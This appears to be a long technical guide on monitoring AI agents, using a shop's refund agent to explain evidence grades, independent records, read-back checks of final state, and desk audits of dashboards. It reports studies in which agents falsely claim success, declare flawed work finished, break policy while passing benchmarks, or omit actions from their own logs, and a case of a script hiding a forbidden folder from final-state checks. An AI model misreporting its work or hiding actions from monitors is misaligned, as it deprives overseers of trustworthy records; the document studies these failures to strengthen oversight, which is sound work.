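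Each Agent Flight Recorder entry has a field for effects, which the OpenTelemetry span lacks. The field can hold a change in state, a return value or an external response. If the shop's recorder puts the processor's "ok" there, the "effects" field contains an acknowledgement. Sealing it would prove that the shop received "ok" and had not altered it since, but a signed log of requests and replies would still contain no new information about the ledger.

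### Evidence grades and declared scope

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade records by the strongest tampering they can expose.

| Grade | Typical record | Tampering that an auditor could detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | None |
| 1 | An ordinary log that the provider controls | Changes by the agent |
| 2 | Signed entries whose fingerprints an outside witness holds | Also later changes by the operator, host or provider |
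| 3 | Records from protected hardware that certifies which code produced them | Also inventions by the provider before sealing |

An audit's grade is the lowest grade of any record its conclusion depends on, so one ordinary log can lower an otherwise well-protected audit to grade 1.

These grades do not rank records by how much they reveal about the world. If the shop runs its harness on protected hardware and seals the processor's "ok", the record could reach grade 3 even though the processor lost the refund. An unsigned extract from the processor's ledger would get grade 1 at most, but it would show that the refund was missing. The extract's grade is still useful, because the auditor can tell from it that someone could have edited the file on its way from the processor.

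Ghanem and Al-Bander treat a record's coverage as a separate matter and illustrate it with figures from Joel Hillier of the verification company Certisyn. Hillier's system made 4,734 observations of 3,413 public web addresses and stored fingerprints of what it read. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. At 74 of them, it had received exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it was set to read. At the other eight, the same limit had cut off compressed data.

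The fingerprint of a truncated page is correct, but it covers only the first part of the page. Raising the evidence grade, by having the operator sign the fingerprint and an outside party witness it, would not fix this, because the missing text is not the result of tampering.

A check can also measure the wrong property. Of 298 pages whose fingerprint changed between observations, 294 had the same length as before, so a monitor that compared only lengths would have missed those changes.

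Ghanem and Al-Bander want every record that supports a conclusion to carry a scope declaration, which states whether the observation finished, what population the record came from, and what the writer left out and why. If the scope is unknown, the record can support conclusions only about what was observed.

For the shop's harness log, the declaration might state that logging ran without interruption in March, that the population is all calls to `issue_refund`, and that the log excludes refunds that staff made by hand. An auditor could then see that the log contains calls rather than ledger entries. The declaration helps only if its author describes the population that precisely, because "all refunds in March" would hide this distinction.

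### Three verdicts on a month of emails

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) shows how an auditor can combine records from different writers, using an invented example in which no agent was run. In the example, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm says a person approves every external email.

Zhao and colleagues first turn this into a claim that an auditor can check: for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person had already approved a permission that covered it. The permission, called a grant, must name the recipient and contain a fingerprint of the attachment. The auditor has the agent's own log, the log of the server that issues grants, and the mail gateway's delivery log.

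There are three possible verdicts.

- **Contradicted:** The records establish that at least one email broke the rule. If the violation is a missing grant, the grant log must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** There is evidence that the records captured every relevant email, and every one of them met the rule.
- **Undecidable:** The records establish neither. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

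We can't decide the claim from the agent's configuration alone. The configuration may include an approval step, but it doesn't record what the agent sent in March. The other records lead to different findings for different emails.

| Email | What the records contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| `tx-19` | The agent's log, an earlier grant and the gateway's delivery entry agree on the recipient and attachment | Met the rule |
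| `tx-23` | The agent's log has a confirmation from its own chat window, and the gateway delivered the email, but the complete grant log has no matching grant | Broke the rule |
| `tx-31` | The agent's log names no grant, and a storage migration destroyed the grant log for that hour | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway has a delivery from the agent's account that is missing from the agent's signed log | Undecidable |

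The email `tx-23` alone contradicts the claim about March. Its confirmation resembles an approval, but the agent's own interface generated it, and the rule requires a grant from the server. An auditor with only the agent's log might have accepted the confirmation.

For `tx-31`, the grant may never have existed, or the migration may have destroyed the only record of it. Calling this a violation would treat a missing record as proof that no grant was issued. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failing.

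The fourth email is missing from the agent's log even though the log's signature and hash chain are valid. The gateway's record proves that someone sent the email, but not who, because the account is shared. The shop can avoid this problem with refunds by giving its agent a separate login at the processor. If staff and the agent share one login, the ledger may show an unexpected refund but not who issued it.

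### Why the agent's log cannot settle the claim

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the agent's log alone can never support such a claim. The proof assumes that the agent, or the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. It also assumes that outside writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them.

Consider two possible histories of March.

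1. In history w₁, the agent sends emails a and b. Both have valid grants, and the agent logs both. The claim is true.
2. In history w₂, the agent sends a, b and a third email, c, which has no grant. It logs a and b but leaves out c. The claim is false.

The log is the same in w₁ and w₂ (L(w₁) = L(w₂)), so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. The only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁.

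The same argument applies to any set of records. If the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record, no sound method can return "supported". Sealing the agent's log does not help, because the entries for a and b carry valid signatures in both histories. An outside witness who holds their fingerprints would find no mismatch. Wang's argument about the refund that timed out has the same structure.

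Adding the gateway's log lets the auditor tell the histories apart, because the log contains c only in w₂. This works only if the gateway covers every route. If the agent can also send mail through a personal web account, there is a third history in which c went that way, and an auditor who doesn't find c in the log again can't tell whether it was sent.

The assumptions are generous to the agent, since a real harness can also record events that never happened, as in Dai and colleagues' test. Dropping the assumption that every recorded event happened would not make the agent's log more conclusive, because the auditor would have more possible histories to rule out. It would, however, weaken any contradictions that relied on the agent's report that an action had taken place.

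The proof also shows that disproving the statement that every refund went through takes less evidence than supporting it. A single lost refund, confirmed in a complete ledger, is enough to disprove it. To support it, the shop needs a list of all the refunds the agent requested, from a source that would include any the harness left out, and a ledger entry for each.

### Cost, privacy and gaps

Keeping independent records added little direct overhead in the tests. The outside log of Dai and colleagues had to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, although their version stored 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. Agent Flight Recorder added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, and publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 entries cost $2.30. These figures leave out staff time and the work of getting access to another team's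 or company's records, which may well be the larger expense.

Personal data is a harder problem. OpenTelemetry cites storage costs and privacy as reasons to leave model inputs and outputs out of traces by default, and warns that tool arguments and results may contain sensitive information. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that higher evidence grades mean keeping more records in a more durable form, and recommend protecting only the records a conclusion depends on.

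Zhao and colleagues similarly propose that an independent record keep only the fields that the auditor's rule needs. The mail gateway in the example stores a fingerprint of each attachment, which is enough to match the attachment to a grant without giving the auditor the document. For a refund, the order number, amount, time and login would usually be enough, and the customer's conversation could stay out of the log. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each entry with a separate key, so an operator can open some entries for an auditor and keep the rest closed. That works only while the operator cooperates, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read every entry in it.

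Independent records also have gaps. The outside log of Dai and colleagues does not contain a run's last tool output, because the harness never sends that output back to the model. The log has only the exit code of the process that produced the output. The grant server in the email example lost an hour of data, and a gateway does not record anything that bypasses it.

An incomplete record can still expose a false claim, as `tx-23` does, and comparing two records with different gaps can reveal omissions in each. But they cannot rule out an action that took a route neither of them covers. An operator who needs to rule this out has to close the other routes, as Dai and colleagues did by confining each run to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy.

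For refunds, the most useful independent record is the ledger that the processor already keeps for its own accounts. The shop needs permission to read it and a query that returns the right entry.

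## Checking the resulting state by a separate read

A read-back is a separate, read-only query of the world state after an action. For order 8841, it means looking up the refund in the payment processor's ledger once the agent has called `issue_refund`. The harness or the monitoring program should run the query, because an agent in charge of its own check can skip it or misreport the result.

1. Write the postcondition.
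2. Choose a way of reading that state that does not share the action's likely faults.
3. Read the state and save the result.
4. Let the agent act.
5. Wait long enough for the change to become visible.
6. Read the state again by the same route.
7. Record whether the postcondition is true, false or unknown, with the time and the values read.

The route matters because one fault can corrupt both the action and the reading. Suppose `issue_refund` and the lookup share a cache of refunds in the shop's tool library. The lookup may then return a refund that the processor never recorded. A separate program that queries the processor directly with its own login avoids this. To test the route, a staff member can issue a small refund by hand on the processor's website. If the lookup finds it, the data must come from the processor, because nothing passed through the agent's tools.

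The program should search by order number rather than by the refund ID in the reply, because a search by ID would miss a second refund under another ID. The query can also fail silently, so it needs the read-call checks that Dip and colleagues tested.

The reading before the action may show that a colleague already refunded the $120 that morning, in which case the agent should not act. Without the earlier reading, a monitor that checks only afterward would attribute the colleague's refund to the agent.

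Some actions destroy the old values, so a program has to save them when the action happens. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for undoing agents' actions. When an agent changes a database, a program between the agent and the database saves the original rows in the same transaction as the change.

A read may itself change the state, as when fetching an email marks it as read. *StateForge* (2026), a method for building practice environments for agents, tests for this by comparing the state before and after each tool call. It requires that read tools change nothing and that write tools change only what they declare.

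### The refund's postcondition in full

Let A be the set of refunds against order 8841 in the processor's ledger, leaving out any with the status "failed" or "canceled". The postcondition is

C = [A contains exactly one refund] ∧ [its amount is 120.00] ∧ [its currency is US dollars] ∧ [its status is "succeeded"] ∧ [it goes to the card that paid for order 8841],

where ∧ means "and". The shop's deadline for C is the end of the day.

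An engineer in a hurry might only test whether the ledger has a refund row for the order. The two checks give different results.

| Refunds on order 8841 in the ledger | "A refund row exists" | Full postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| One of $120, succeeded, to the right card | True | True |
| One of $12, succeeded | True | False |
| Two of $120, both succeeded | True | False |
| One of $120, succeeded, to another card | True | False |
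| One of $120, failed | True | False |
| One of $120, pending | True | Unknown before the deadline |
| None, ten seconds after the request | False | Unknown |
| None, at the end of the day | False | False |

The simple check is a real measurement because it depends on the ledger, but it accepts a refund of a tenth of the right amount. The statuses are realistic. According to *The Refund object*, by the payment company Stripe, a refund can be pending, waiting for further action, succeeded, failed or canceled, so a refund record does not prove that anyone received money.

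### Reading before a retry

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a wrapper, which is a layer of code around each tool call. The wrapper reads the resulting state before it repeats an action whose outcome is uncertain. The paper considers four failure modes.

- **Timeout after dispatch:** The server has started or finished the action, but its reply does not arrive in time.
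- **Delayed visibility:** The action succeeds, but a read soon afterwards returns the old state.
- **Partial success:** Only some of the action's effects occur, perhaps with a success code.
- **Stale conflict:** The action fails because another program has changed the data since the agent last read it.

After an ambiguous reply, the wrapper waits and then runs a verifier that returns true, false or unknown. If the result is true, the wrapper reports success without retrying. If it is false, the wrapper sends the action again with an idempotency key, so that the server can recognise a repeat. If it is unknown, the wrapper waits and tries again, up to a limit. At the limit it reports failure, so a reported failure can mean either that the action failed or that its result could not be verified.

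The researchers ran Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. They injected the four faults at three levels, with a 5%, 20% or 35% chance of a timeout. The comparison agent retried after an error without checking the state. Each agent ran 25 times in each setting, for a total of 300 runs.

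| Task and fault level | Success, blind retry | Success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, blind retry | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

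The wrapper reduced duplicates in every setting, and four of the six reductions are statistically significant at the 5% level. Reading the state may not account for the whole reduction, because the researchers also told the comparison agent not to use idempotency keys.

A smaller test, on the customer task with medium faults, measured the effects of verifying and retrying separately. Blind retrying succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. Verifying without ever retrying succeeded in 80% and produced duplicates in 20%, while the full wrapper succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. Verification therefore seems to matter more than retrying. The duplicates that appeared without retries must have had another source, perhaps the model itself calling the tool again.

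The results also depend on what the postcondition leaves out. With high faults, the wrapped agent produced duplicates in 20% of its customer runs but still had a 100% success rate. The published postcondition for that task checks the customer's status and activation time but not the number of welcome messages, although the task called for exactly one. In the smaller test, the success and duplicate rates add to 100% for all three versions, so duplicates seem to have counted as failures there.

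For a monitor, the algorithm's more serious gap is that it runs the verifier only after an ambiguous reply and accepts a plain success reply without checking it. If the processor replies "ok" and then loses the refund, the wrapper reports success. In the earlier example of a thousand refunds, the processor replied "ok" for 45 of the 50 failures, and this algorithm would have checked none of them. The wrapper mainly guards against paying twice. To catch silent failures, the monitor has to read the ledger after every reply.

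### Reading before the final claim

Wang's AFT-Bench tests whether reading the state also corrects the agent's final report. Each comparison changes only the tool's interface and keeps the task, simulated system, injected fault and model the same. In the verification test, the tool sometimes reported success when the requested state was not in place, or failure when it already was. Only one of the two interfaces let the agent check whether the state was in place.

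Verification cut the rate of incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs (95% confidence interval 18.1 to 37.5). The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wang reads the traces as showing that GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence and could use it. Even without the evidence, though, its final reports were cautious enough to avoid the false claims. A cautious report avoids making the customer a false promise, but the shop still doesn't know whether she has her money, because no model can tell a paid refund from a lost one if the replies are identical.

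The gain was larger, at 51.9 points over 27 pairs, when an action had only partly succeeded and the reply overstated its success. Wang chose workloads in which verification should matter, so these figures indicate how much verification helps once a fault has occurred, not how often such faults occur in practice.

An agent can also take a measurement and then ignore it. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy (2026) had four models write code that builds mechanical parts from written specifications. The same software that built each part could measure it exactly. In this study, a false success was a valid part that the agent declared finished although it failed at least one requirement.

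| Arrangement | False successes in 156 attempts | Completion claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 22 | 64% |
| Measurements, but the agent could claim completion for code it had not measured | 14 | 68% |
| Measurements, and the harness accepted a claim only after measuring the final code | 5 | 96% |

The drop from 14 to 5 could be chance (p = 0.056), but the rise in correct claims from 68% to 96% is too large to be chance. Most of the benefit came from requiring the measurement before the claim. Even then, one agent built a bushing, a kind of sleeve, whose 30 mm bore stopped halfway. The agent noted this in its final reply but still declared the part finished. The harness should therefore compare the reading with the postcondition in ordinary code instead of letting the agent judge.

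### Grading benchmarks by the final state

Researchers who build a simulated world can read all of it, so several benchmarks grade agents by checking the world's final state. τ-bench, like its successor tau2-bench, compares the final database with a known goal state. *Counsel* (2026) explains that τ-bench also checks whether the agent told the customer required facts, such as a price.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added tests of particular conditions. In a telecom task, a setup function might turn on the phone's airplane mode. A solution function turns it off, and an assertion function tests whether the phone has service. Telecom tasks are graded only on these assertions, so an agent can pass with any sequence of steps that reaches the right state.

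In a benchmark such as tau2-bench, the simulated database is the whole world. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) gives an order status of "refunded" as an example of what the benchmark's database check compares with the expected state. That status is enough to establish that the simulated refund happened, whereas the same status in a real shop's orders database is not.

ThinkingBox applies the method to office work. Li, Ko and colleagues at Microsoft and four universities wrote its 507 tasks, which cover retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026). Each task has one correct final state, and the grader rejects any run with missing, wrong or extra changes. The researchers ran each model 20 times on every task.

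| Model | Average run succeeds | At least one of 20 runs succeeds | All 20 runs succeed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Kimi-K3 could do almost every task at least once, but was unlikely to do the same task 20 times without a failure. An operator who sees an agent complete one test refund has therefore learned little about whether the next refund will succeed, and needs to check the resulting state after each one.

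Li and colleagues also counted how many of the 79,853 failed runs of 12 models would have looked complete to a monitor that did not read the state.

| What the monitor would have seen | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent ended with a completion marker and no open question | 84.9% |
| It had also called a tool that changes the state | 80.9% |
| The last tool reply also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

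These 12 models made 121,680 runs, of which 41,827 succeeded. At least 56% of the runs that met all three conditions were failures, compared with 66% of all runs. The share is 56% if every successful run met the conditions, and higher if some did not.

In 43% of the failed runs, the final state contained changes that nobody wanted. The refund's postcondition catches a second refund on order 8841, but not a stray one on order 8842. The shop can find stray refunds by listing every refund made under the agent's login each day and matching each one to a request.

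ThinkingBox doesn't grade the agent's final message in 477 of the 507 tasks, so an agent that makes the right changes but misreports them still passes.

### Delays and costs

A missing entry is stronger evidence of failure the longer the monitor has waited. Suppose 5% of the shop's refunds fail, and 10% of the successful ones are still missing from the ledger ten seconds after the request. Only 34% of the refunds missing at that point have failed. If just 0.1% of successful refunds are still missing after five minutes, 98% of the refunds missing then have failed. The monitor should record "unknown" at ten seconds and read again later. An engineer can choose the deadline by measuring how long successful refunds usually take to appear.

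A completed refund can also fail later. If the customer has closed her account, her bank may send the money back, which can take up to 30 days, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. The refund's status then changes to "failed". The shop should therefore record the time of each "true" result and check the refund again after a month.

Verification can also use many tokens. In the study of mechanical parts, agents that worked from measurements used about 13 times as many input tokens per attempt as those that made a single attempt. Many of these tokens come from passing the measurements through a model. A harness that compares a ledger entry with a postcondition in ordinary code uses no tokens.

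The shop can make fewer queries by fetching the whole day's refunds together, but it would then find a lost refund hours later. A check after each refund could catch the loss in time to stop the agent from telling the customer that her money is on its way. A sensible compromise is to check large refunds immediately and the rest in the evening.

### Effects that are hard to read

The shop cannot check some effects with a separate read. For example, it cannot open a customer's mailbox to see whether an email arrived. Guo and colleagues point out that a remote service's state is visible only through that service's own API. If the API offers no suitable query, the monitor should record "unknown".

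Sometimes the monitor can check only a weaker postcondition. For example, the email provider may be able to confirm that the customer's mail server accepted the message, but not that she received it. The monitor should then record "accepted by mail server", not "customer informed".

Other effects disappear before the final reading. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that runs a script, `audit.py`, while editing a document. The script secretly creates a forbidden folder, and a later cleanup step removes it. The agent's log shows only that the script ran, and the final state contains no trace of the folder.

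Their system, RAS-Eval, takes readings throughout the run. A rule such as

G ¬d

means that at every step (G) it is not the case (¬) that the folder exists (d). Reading the whole computer after each step would cost too much, so RAS-Eval reads only the facts that its rules mention. It takes one reading per recorded tool event, so it would still miss a folder that a script created and deleted within a single call.

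Refunds are easier to check if the processor's ledger keeps every entry. If a payment goes to the wrong card and someone reverses it an hour later, the balance ends up unchanged, but the ledger still has both entries.

### Correct results by forbidden steps

Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days and the agent refunds order 8841 on day 45. The ledger has exactly the entry the postcondition requires, but the agent broke the policy. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this corrupt success and measures how common it is on τ-bench.

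They had GPT-5 read each transcript alongside the policy and the expected result. A success counted as clean only if GPT-5 found that the agent had followed the policy and described it accurately, done what it claimed, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

| Model | Retail: benchmark success | Retail: clean success | Airline: benchmark success | Airline: clean success |
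|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved at least one violation. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 was ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking on the benchmark's own score but behind it on clean successes.

In the airline tasks, actions that broke the policy made up 24% to 35% of each model's violations. Many of the others were false statements, such as an invented rule or a wrong price. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge flagged and confirmed about 94% of them. They did not read the unflagged successes in the same way, so the judge may have missed some violations.

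A read-back of the refund can establish only that the customer received $120, not whether she was entitled to it. The shop could partly check her entitlement with a second read, by requiring its returns system to contain an accepted return for order 8841, dated before the refund and within the 30 days. Checking what the agent told the customer still requires the transcript.

### Testing the check

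A check of the final state can be wrong. Cao and colleagues found that τ-bench's simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to act. Some of these runs passed by accident. In other cases, the database comparison rejected a legitimate solution that the benchmark's written criteria accepted.

After a critical review of their own checks, Rodrigues and colleagues added several more, including one for the depth of each hole, and regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen passes became failures, and no failure became a pass. Seventeen of those 18 were false successes. The whole set contained 48 false successes, so the original checks had missed 35% of them.

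One agent had made a plate with four holes that were 5 mm deep in 8 mm of material, so they did not go all the way through. Only the new depth check caught this. The original checks had the same kind of flaw as a test for whether a refund row exists.

No failure became a pass, which is unsurprising because adding requirements makes a check harder to pass. But a check can also be too strict. A mechanical engineer on the team graded 81 of the parts without seeing the program's verdicts and disagreed with the program on 14. Ten of the disagreements were about one L-shaped bracket. Its specification did not make clear whether an 8 mm wall stood inside the base or was added to it, so the correct depth could be 40 mm or 48 mm. In the other four, the engineer passed parts that the program had failed.

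A refund can be just as ambiguous. If the customer paid $110 for the goods and $10 for delivery, "refund the order" could mean $110 or $120. The shop has to decide which before it writes the postcondition, or the check will report errors that are really disagreements about the policy.

Barres and colleagues test their checks by running them on known states. A program applies the setup functions and then the solution functions, and confirms that the task counts as solved at the end and not before. The shop can do the same with the eight ledger states in the table above. An engineer enters each one in a test copy of the ledger, runs the check, and compares the result with the table's last column.

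## Auditing on paper: tracing each monitoring figure to its source

In a desk audit, the auditor classifies each figure on a dashboard by reading the code that produces it. The auditor needs the source code, the database queries and the documentation for any outside service, but doesn't have to run anything.

1. List every figure, alert and status that the pipeline shows, including those in emailed reports and alerts that have never gone off.
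2. Follow each one back, through every query and copied table, to the line of code that first writes the value.
3. Record which component writes it, whether it does so before or after the effect, and what data it uses.
4. Write down what the figure would show if the action had silently failed. For order 8841, this means that the processor replied "ok" but its ledger has no refund.
5. Use that answer to label the figure an echo or a measurement. Label it mixed if it combines both kinds of data, and unknown if the auditor can't find out what writes it.

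An audit stays small when it starts from the monitoring figures and traces each one back to its source. Jeon (2026), in *Empty Intersection*, examined a system that held 194,620 rows of data and used them to decide, in two places, whether a repair had worked. One of these decisions used 24 values, all written by the system itself. Jeon then labelled the rows by how the system had produced them. A richer set of labels raised the share of labelled rows from 36.1% to 98.4%, but neither decision changed, because none of the newly labelled rows was among the 32 that the decisions used. An auditor who started from the decisions would have had only those 32 rows to examine. The study shows that broad labelling can miss the rows that matter, but it covers a single anonymised system, so it can't establish how often this happens.

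Software can do part of the tracing. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that turns an agent's session into a graph, so a reviewer can start from a claim in the agent's report and follow links back to the commands, files and tests behind it. The program copies these records from the transcript, but a model decides which of them support the claim, so an auditor should still read the records.

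### Six figures on a refund dashboard

Suppose the shop's agent called `issue_refund` 1,000 times in March, requesting an average refund of $60. The processor returned the success code 200 for 995 of the calls, but only 950 refunds reached the ledger. The auditor fills in this worksheet for the six figures on the dashboard.

| Figure | First writer | Before or after the effect | Data | If the $120 refund silently failed | Label |
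|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds completed: 995 | Harness | Possibly before | Replies with code 200 | Would still count it | Echo |
| Amount refunded: $59,700 | Model | Before | The amount in each call that got a 200 | Would still include the $120 | Echo |
| Net sales: $412,300 | Nightly job | After | Payments in the ledger, minus "amount refunded" | Would be $120 too low | Mixed |
| Agent: healthy | Harness | Unrelated | A signal sent every minute | Would still be green | Echo |
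| Refunds settled: 995 | Accounting plug-in | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ledger matches: 950 of 1,000 | Nightly job | After | Each logged call, compared with the ledger | Would show one match fewer | Measurement |

The "Amount refunded" chart reads a table of daily totals, which an hourly job fills by summing a column in the harness's log. The harness adds a row to that log when a 200 response arrives, but it copies the amount from the agent's call. The source is therefore the model, which wrote each amount before the processor received the request.

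"Refunds completed" leaves out the five calls that returned an error, so the auditor can note beside the label that the only failures the count could include are silent ones.

The job calculates "net sales" by taking total payments from the ledger, $472,000, and subtracting the refunds that the agent requested, whether or not customers received them. The ledger payments make the figure look more trustworthy than it is. If the 45 silently lost refunds also averaged $60, true net sales are $415,000, and the dashboard figure is $2,700 too low.

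The status "Agent: healthy" depends on a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals. According to *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), which describes a system for managing deployed agents, a heartbeat shows only that the program has reported recently. Judging an action requires other records, such as a receipt from the outside service. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose a draft standard in which a server marks an agent as unreachable when its heartbeats stop, and records the source of every claim about the agent's state. This would keep a crashed agent from appearing healthy, but a running agent would still appear healthy after a refund was lost.

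The shop can't read the code of the accounting plug-in that supplies "refunds settled". The plug-in's figure matches the harness's log but not the ledger, which suggests the plug-in copies the log. The auditor should still leave the label as "unknown" until the plug-in's maker explains where the figure comes from.

### Attempts counted as results

The "refunds completed" figure actually counts attempted refunds. The software developer Leth (2026), in *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't*, found the same fault in a feature built with a coding agent. The feature notifies search engines when a page on Leth's website changes. It reported every page it tried to submit as submitted, even though the search service was rejecting all of them. Leth noticed only while looking for something else.

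Leth found a similar fault that week in a tool for emptying the website's page cache. The tool reported success even when given the name of a nonexistent page, because it confirmed only that it had sent the command. Leth's notes for that quarter listed three features with this kind of defect. A counter with this kind of defect is easy to recognise in a desk audit, because the line that adds one to the count runs whether or not the service accepts the page.

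### One echo in several charts

"Refunds completed", "amount refunded" and the refund part of "net sales" all come from the harness's log, and "refunds settled" may as well. A manager sees 995 in two places and a matching amount of $59,700, which is 995 refunds at $60 each. The ledger comparison is the only figure that would reveal the lost refunds, but because it is also the only one that disagrees, the manager might naturally conclude that it is broken.

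Agreement is strong evidence only if the sources can fail separately. If three independent checks each missed one failed refund in ten, all three would miss about one in a thousand. But if three charts use the same log, and that log misses one failed refund in ten, all three charts will miss the same one in ten.

To avoid this, the auditor can group the figures in the worksheet by the record they draw on and treat each group as one source. The shop's dashboard then has one source for the number of refunds sent, one for the number that arrived, and a plug-in of unknown origin.

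### A release gate that skipped its checks

Even a figure that draws on the right data can hide failures if the failed cases drop out before the program counts them. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes this fault in a release gate, an automatic check that a new version of a program must pass before release. The gate tested a set of detectors that look for specified conditions in stored sensor data. On one run, it reported a pass after 48 seconds, though it had run neither of its two false-alarm checks and only six of its eight consistency checks.

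One of the databases had not been set up, so every check that needed it raised an error. The gate recorded those checks as unavailable and removed them. Let E be the set of checks that should run, A the set that produced a result, and V the number of failures in A. For false alarms, the gate's rule was

pass if V = 0.

When A is empty, V is zero and the gate passes. The consistency rule had the same flaw. It failed a run only when the combined result was "false", so a run with no results, whose combined result was "no answer", would also pass.

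The builds stayed green for about two weeks. Jeon describes a repair that amounts to

pass if V = 0 and A = E,

with a third verdict, "unable to determine", for runs in which some checks are missing. This verdict blocks the release. The next build failed, on the same six of eight checks that the gate had been passing. Six of the eleven tests written for the new rule failed when run on the old code.

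The repair did not show that the detectors were any good. Separate work found one that triggered by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points. If that detector had stopped working, the repaired gate would still have passed.

Jeon gives eight more cases in which a description of a system stood in for evidence of its state.

| Evidence | Wrong conclusion | Check that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| A code comment about demo rows with no source label | The sensor table contains such rows | Count them: there are none in 124,432 rows |
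| A text search for source labels | The search found every label | List the labels in the data: two more exist |
| A file that declares a table with three columns | The live table has three columns | Inspect the live table: it has eight |
| Backup files with the right size and fingerprint | The backups work | Restore one: it fails |
| The order of four tied rows in a report | The order is fixed | Run the query again |
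| A configured cache lifetime in LiteLLM, a gateway for language models | The cache uses that lifetime | Check it where the cache writes an entry: the default of 60 seconds applies |
| The deletion of a sensitive word list from the latest version of a repository | The list is gone | Read the history: an earlier version still has it |
| A count of free cache slots in vLLM, a program that runs language models | That many slots are free | Compare the count with the cache's capacity |

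The vLLM counter is the most similar to the shop's dashboard. The program added 1,500 slots to the count each time it released an allocation, even though releasing the same allocation again freed no more slots. Over six steps, the count rose from 8,192, the cache's full capacity, to 15,692. The program then accepted an input one slot larger than the whole cache.

The undeclared columns went unnoticed because the declaration, the file of starting data and the program that generated that file all agreed. None of the three depended on the live table, and neither did the four charts.

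According to Jeon, a single query, command or comparison would have caught seven of the nine errors, so the missing check is often easy to run. The cases can't be used to estimate how common the fault is, because Jeon found all nine, including the two in public projects, and kept no record of how many systems turned out to have no such error.

### A third state for "not checked"

A light that is either green or red cannot show that nothing was checked. Jeon argues that a third state for this has to be added deliberately, because a rule that counts violations will otherwise treat an empty set as a pass. The display should also show the number of cases checked beside the number expected, and the program should calculate the expected number from the list of cases so that it updates when someone adds a case.

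The shop's ledger comparison should also report lookups that fail. Suppose the processor is unreachable for 200 of the 1,000 lookups, and the nightly job drops them. It finds 760 matches among the remaining 800, or 95%, the same rate as before. The dashboard should instead show 760 matched, 40 missing and 200 not checked. It would be even worse for the job to start from the ledger's entries and look for each one in the harness's log. It would then show 950 of 950 matched, because lost refunds have no ledger entries.

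An alert that always reads zero needs the same care. Jeon distinguishes three explanations: the program checked and found no violation, no input could ever trigger the alert, or the check never ran. An auditor can often rule out the second by reading the code, but needs a record of how many cases were checked to rule out the third.

Some widely used tools still show skipped checks as passes. On GitHub, a skipped job has the status "Success" and doesn't block a merge, even if the repository requires that job (*Status checks*). *Troubleshooting required status checks* warns that when one job fails, GitHub skips the jobs that depend on it, and these may not block the merge either. If a filter skips a whole workflow, however, its checks stay "Pending" and do block the merge. A monitor that counts green checks on a coding agent's work could therefore include tests that never ran.

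CircleCI, which runs such tests for software teams, had planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as "success". It decided not to report them at all, so that required checks must run, according to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*. Broadcom's *Results Reported by the Scanner* describes an older approach, in which a security scanner has separate results for "Not Checked" and "Unknown", alongside pass, fail and error.

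### Keeping the request and the result in separate fields

Engineers can prevent some of these mistakes by storing the requested state and the current state separately. In Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many computers, most objects have two parts. The *API Conventions* define the `spec` as the state the user wants and the `status` as the current state. If a user asks for five copies of a web server and only three are running, the `spec` records five and the `status` records three.

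Users should be able to change the `spec` but only read the `status`, while the controllers that carry out the changes should have the opposite permissions. When a user creates or replaces an object, the server must ignore any `status` values in the request so that the user can't accidentally overwrite an observation.

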